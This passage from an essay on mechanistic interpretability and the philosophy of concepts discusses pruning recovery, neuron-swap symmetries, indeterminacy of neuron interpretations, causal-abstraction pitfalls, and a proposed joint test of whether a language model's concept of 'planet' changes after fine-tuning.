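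The model DistilBERT recovered quickly. Its F1 score, which measures accuracy at finding names on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning and rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The distribution across layers of neurons that responded strongly to location names also changed. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of these neurons, at 22 per cent. After retraining, its share was 9 per cent, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20 per cent.

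Neurons that took over had often responded to something related. One neuron in layer 5 at first responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes, "Palestinian" and "Damascus" were among its top words. After eight passes, it responded most to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", but "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were back in the top five. Lo and colleagues warn that what a neuron responded to originally is only loosely connected to what it responds to later.

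If the model recognises location names as before, it is natural to say that it has the same concept in largely different neurons. The retraining data labelled the locations, so the model may have lost the concept and learned it again. The relearned concept could still be the same one, just as a person who relearns a word after a stroke can mean by it what she meant before.

The study is weaker evidence that the pruned neurons held the concept before pruning. In DistilGPT2, pruning the location neurons reduced the overall score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of neurons at random reduced it from 0.443 to 0.219. Those scores cover all kinds of names, so the location neurons may still have mattered more than the random ones for locations. But the comparison is no evidence that the ranking identified the neurons the task depended on most.

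The network may also have recovered quickly because some of the neurons that Lo and her co-authors left in place had carried information about locations all along. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers may find one mechanism behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. But if features mostly fade, as Masip and colleagues concluded for their image classifier, a network may have to rebuild some of the features it seems to recover.

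### Swapping two neurons

Quine held that a translation can be right or wrong only about dispositions to observable behaviour. With a neural network we can also see every weight and activation, so we might hope to find out which of two rival interpretations is correct. A simple experiment with two neurons seems at first to show that we can't.

Let *x₁* be 1 if a body orbits the Sun directly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *x₂* be 1 if the body is round and 0 if it isn't. A small network computes

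*h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1),  *h₂* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*),  *y* = 2*h₁* − *h₂*.

The first neuron is active for round bodies that orbit the Sun, and the second for irregular ones that do. Now we give each neuron all the weights of the other, both incoming and outgoing:

*h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*),  *h₂* = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1),  *y* = −*h₁* + 2*h₂*.

| Body | Inputs | Original neurons | Original output | Swapped neurons | Swapped output |
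|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Halley's Comet | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The Moon | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The output is the same for every input because we are adding the same two terms in a different order. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and the networks they give all behave alike.

The swap changes only which neuron represents what. The second neuron now represents "round and orbits the Sun", as the first did before, and anyone who can read the weights can see this. The swap resembles Quine's proxy functions, which change what every word refers to without changing any sentence's truth-value, but it does not show that content is indeterminate. That would require a single network with two incompatible interpretations that fit it equally well. The swap is more like Quine's bushes, which have the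 same outer shape but different branches inside.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a general way to match such networks. A one-to-one change of variables, which the paper calls a translation, also maps interventions on one network to interventions on the other. Setting the first neuron to zero in the original network has the same effect as setting the second to zero in the swapped one. The two networks therefore correspond in how they would behave under matching interventions, as well as in how they actually behave.

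A true proxy function would not change any weights. We would say that *x₁* and *x₂* record facts about the proxies of bodies, and that the first neuron represents proxies too. All the weights and activations fit this interpretation, because the calculation is the same whatever the inputs are about. To reject it, we would need facts from outside the network, such as the causal chain from Neptune to the training text. Examining the weights therefore does not resolve the dispute between Quine and his critics.

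### What a set of examples leaves open

Researchers usually decide what a neuron or direction represents by looking at examples. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that no set of examples fully determines the concept. He discusses a network trained to classify scenes such as hangars and airfields, which researchers reported had learned the concept *airplane*. They based this on one neuron, because the parts of pictures that most activated it matched the parts that a separate program had labelled as airplanes. That program could choose only from a fixed list of concepts, so if the network's concept was not on the list, the best match was wrong. People who look at the pictures themselves can think of other concepts, but they can make a similar mistake, because the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where they see a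 plane.

Räz calls this uncertainty about what a neuron responds to a version of Quine's indeterminacy of reference, but it seems less serious than Quine's "gavagai" case because better examples can reduce it. A picture of a polished drainpipe could show whether the neuron responds to tubes or to planes, whereas further pointing never shows whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or its undetached parts.

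The difference between the 2005 and 2006 concepts of "planet" is easy to overlook because eight of the nine bodies that people called planets in 2005 also satisfy the 2006 definition. If we fit a planet probe to sentences about those eight, we can't tell which of the two concepts its direction represents. We still couldn't tell if we found that the direction was active for Neptune and Mars in the B model.

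Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, since a concept that several of them detect independently is more likely to be present, though the result still depends on how reliable those methods are. He also suggests using artificial data in which researchers label the intermediate properties as well as the final classes. For "planet", we could write descriptions of invented bodies and vary their size, shape and neighbours separately. Activation along a direction that represents the old concept should not depend on the neighbours.

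He adds that the concepts in a network may compete for limited space. He compares this to research on how languages name colours. Languages with more colour words divide the whole range differently, so an extra word can move the boundaries of the others. If networks are similar, a model that learns the term "dwarf planet" may also change how it represents asteroids and moons. We should then expect neighbouring features to move somewhat even when the new texts redefine only one word.

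### One network, several explanations

A single network can fit two incompatible accounts of what one of its neurons represents. Suppose a network has two switches as inputs, *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, and should give 1 if exactly one of them is on. It has three neurons:

*n₁* = *p* + *q*,  *n₂* = ReLU(*p* + *q* − 1),  *n₃* = ReLU(1 − *p* − *q*).

Its output is 0.8*n₁* − 1.8*n₂* − 0.2*n₃* + 0.2.

| Switches on | *n₁* | *n₂* | *n₃* | Output |
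|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We could draw a line between 0 and 1 on the scale of *n₁* and say that *n₁* represents "at least one switch is on". The network then outputs 1 when at least one switch is on and *n₂* doesn't indicate that both are. Or we could draw the line between 1 and 2 and say that *n₁* represents "both switches are on". The network then outputs 1 unless *n₁* indicates that both are on or *n₃* indicates that neither is. Both accounts fit every ordinary run.

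An interchange intervention, which puts a value from one run into another, can distinguish the two accounts. We run the network with both switches off, but set *n₁* to 2, its value when both are on. If *n₁* means "at least one", the output should be 1, because *n₂* still doesn't indicate that both are on. On the other account, the output should stay at 0. The output is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.6, which is much closer to 1 than to 0, so the result favours "at least one".

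Several explanations of the same network can pass the same interventions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, did the same task as our switches. It contained 85 different circuits that each performed the task perfectly alone. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations, such as "and" and "or", to its neurons, not counting relabellings such as exchanging 0 and 1. They also tried to locate two candidate algorithms in the network, and found 159 ways of doing so that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

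The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. A language model learns many tasks, so it may allow fewer interpretations than its size suggests. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but they think someone would have to show why the problem disappears in large ones.

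One reply is that we don't need a unique explanation if each candidate predicts the network's behaviour and helps us control it. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but it doesn't help us decide whether a concept has survived. Rival explanations can assign different contents to the same neuron, so whether its content is the same as before can depend on which explanation we choose. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the more optimistic view that we can define precisely how well an explanation fits a network. Even if we can, several incompatible explanations could fit equally well.

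### When the method supplies the answer

In the tests on small networks, each variable of the explanation corresponded to particular neurons, but we could let it correspond to a more complicated function of the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we put no limit on that function, the test can't show which algorithm the network uses. Under fairly weak assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input, we can map any network that solves a task onto any algorithm for it, and every interchange intervention will give the result the algorithm predicts.

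Their experiments went beyond the theorem. In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and then describes Kristi giving something away, and the model should predict "Juana" as the recipient. With complicated mappings, untrained language models with random weights matched the chosen algorithm in 100 per cent of intervention tests. Those models couldn't do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the ability they lacked. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

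Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that we can learn such a mapping from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also think the question of which mappings to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction. This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem makes all such explanations worthless. However, the random models passed on examples held out from training, so we should also test a mapping on different kinds of text.

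Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear mappings can mislead. They begin with a model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones, and imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that this neuron has the value −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that a separate direction has the value −1 for singular subjects. The model writes "is" when the value along that direction is below zero and "are" when it is above zero.

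The activations for "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" are then (−3, −1) and (3, −1), and the model continues both with "is". Suppose we treat the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a single feature and copy its value from the second sentence into the first. This adds (3, 3), which gives (0, 2), so the model writes "are". The verb changes because copying along the diagonal turns a difference in the idle neuron into a change in the direction for number, which makes it look as if gender controlled the verb.

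Such cases also occur in trained models. A common search method found them in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. The paper concludes that passing intervention tests is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to describe the model faithfully.

A search for the new concept of a planet could go wrong in the same way. The original model may have one direction that separates bodies in crowded regions from isolated ones, and another that pushes its answer towards yes or no. A combination of the two might pass as "has cleared its neighbourhood, so is a planet" even if the model never uses crowding to decide whether a body is a planet. We should run the same search on the original model. If it finds the new concept there too, we have no reason to trust its result in the B model.

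### Testing features and credences together

A joint test would combine this kind of intervention with the credence test. Recall the description D of an unnamed round body that thousands of icy neighbours together outweigh. Let D′ be the same description, except that the neighbours are few and tiny. We look for a direction that separates the two in each model, and copy its value from the run on D′ into the run on D. If the model uses this information to decide what is a planet, its credence should change. These figures are invented:

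| Credence in "This body is a planet" | Original | A model | B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given D | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Given D, with the value from D′ | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The result would show that the B model's verdict, unlike the other models' verdicts, depends on whether the body dominates its surroundings. We would want the same result in new wordings and with several methods of finding the direction. We would also ask the models whether the body has a solid surface, because an intervention that changed that answer too would be affecting more than the verdict about planets.

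Using both tests together could correct errors we would make using either alone. If a crosscoder found no shared planet feature, but the two models gave the same credences for many invented bodies and interventions on their different features had the same effects, we could conclude that the role had moved to new features. If the features matched but the credences didn't, we could look for later circuits that now use the old feature differently. If the B model had only memorised "Pluto is not a planet", changing the value for neighbours would make little difference to its credence.

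The joint test might detect a change that no credence could reveal. When the school redefined "trigon" by angles instead of sides, the word's intension stayed the same, but a model might use a direction for equal sides before fine-tuning and one for equal angles afterwards. Intervening on the two directions could show this if we had ruled out parasites and rival explanations. Someone who identifies concepts with intensions would still deny that the concept had changed.

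Even a perfect experiment would leave other questions open. Suppose we train a third copy, the C model, on invented reports of a discovery about how planets form. According to these reports, the process always clears the neighbourhood of a planet's orbit, so astronomers were wrong to think that Pluto was a planet, just as people were once wrong to think that whales were fish. The C model might give the same credences as the B model for every description, using the same feature. Yet we would be inclined to say that the C model had learned something about planets, while the B model had acquired a new definition.

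The joint test can't support this distinction if the two models have the same credences and the same circuits. The updating test could distinguish the models only if we put the discovery into the original model's context and left the definition out. That choice again depends on our own judgment that the discovery is evidence about planets and the definition is evidence about a word.
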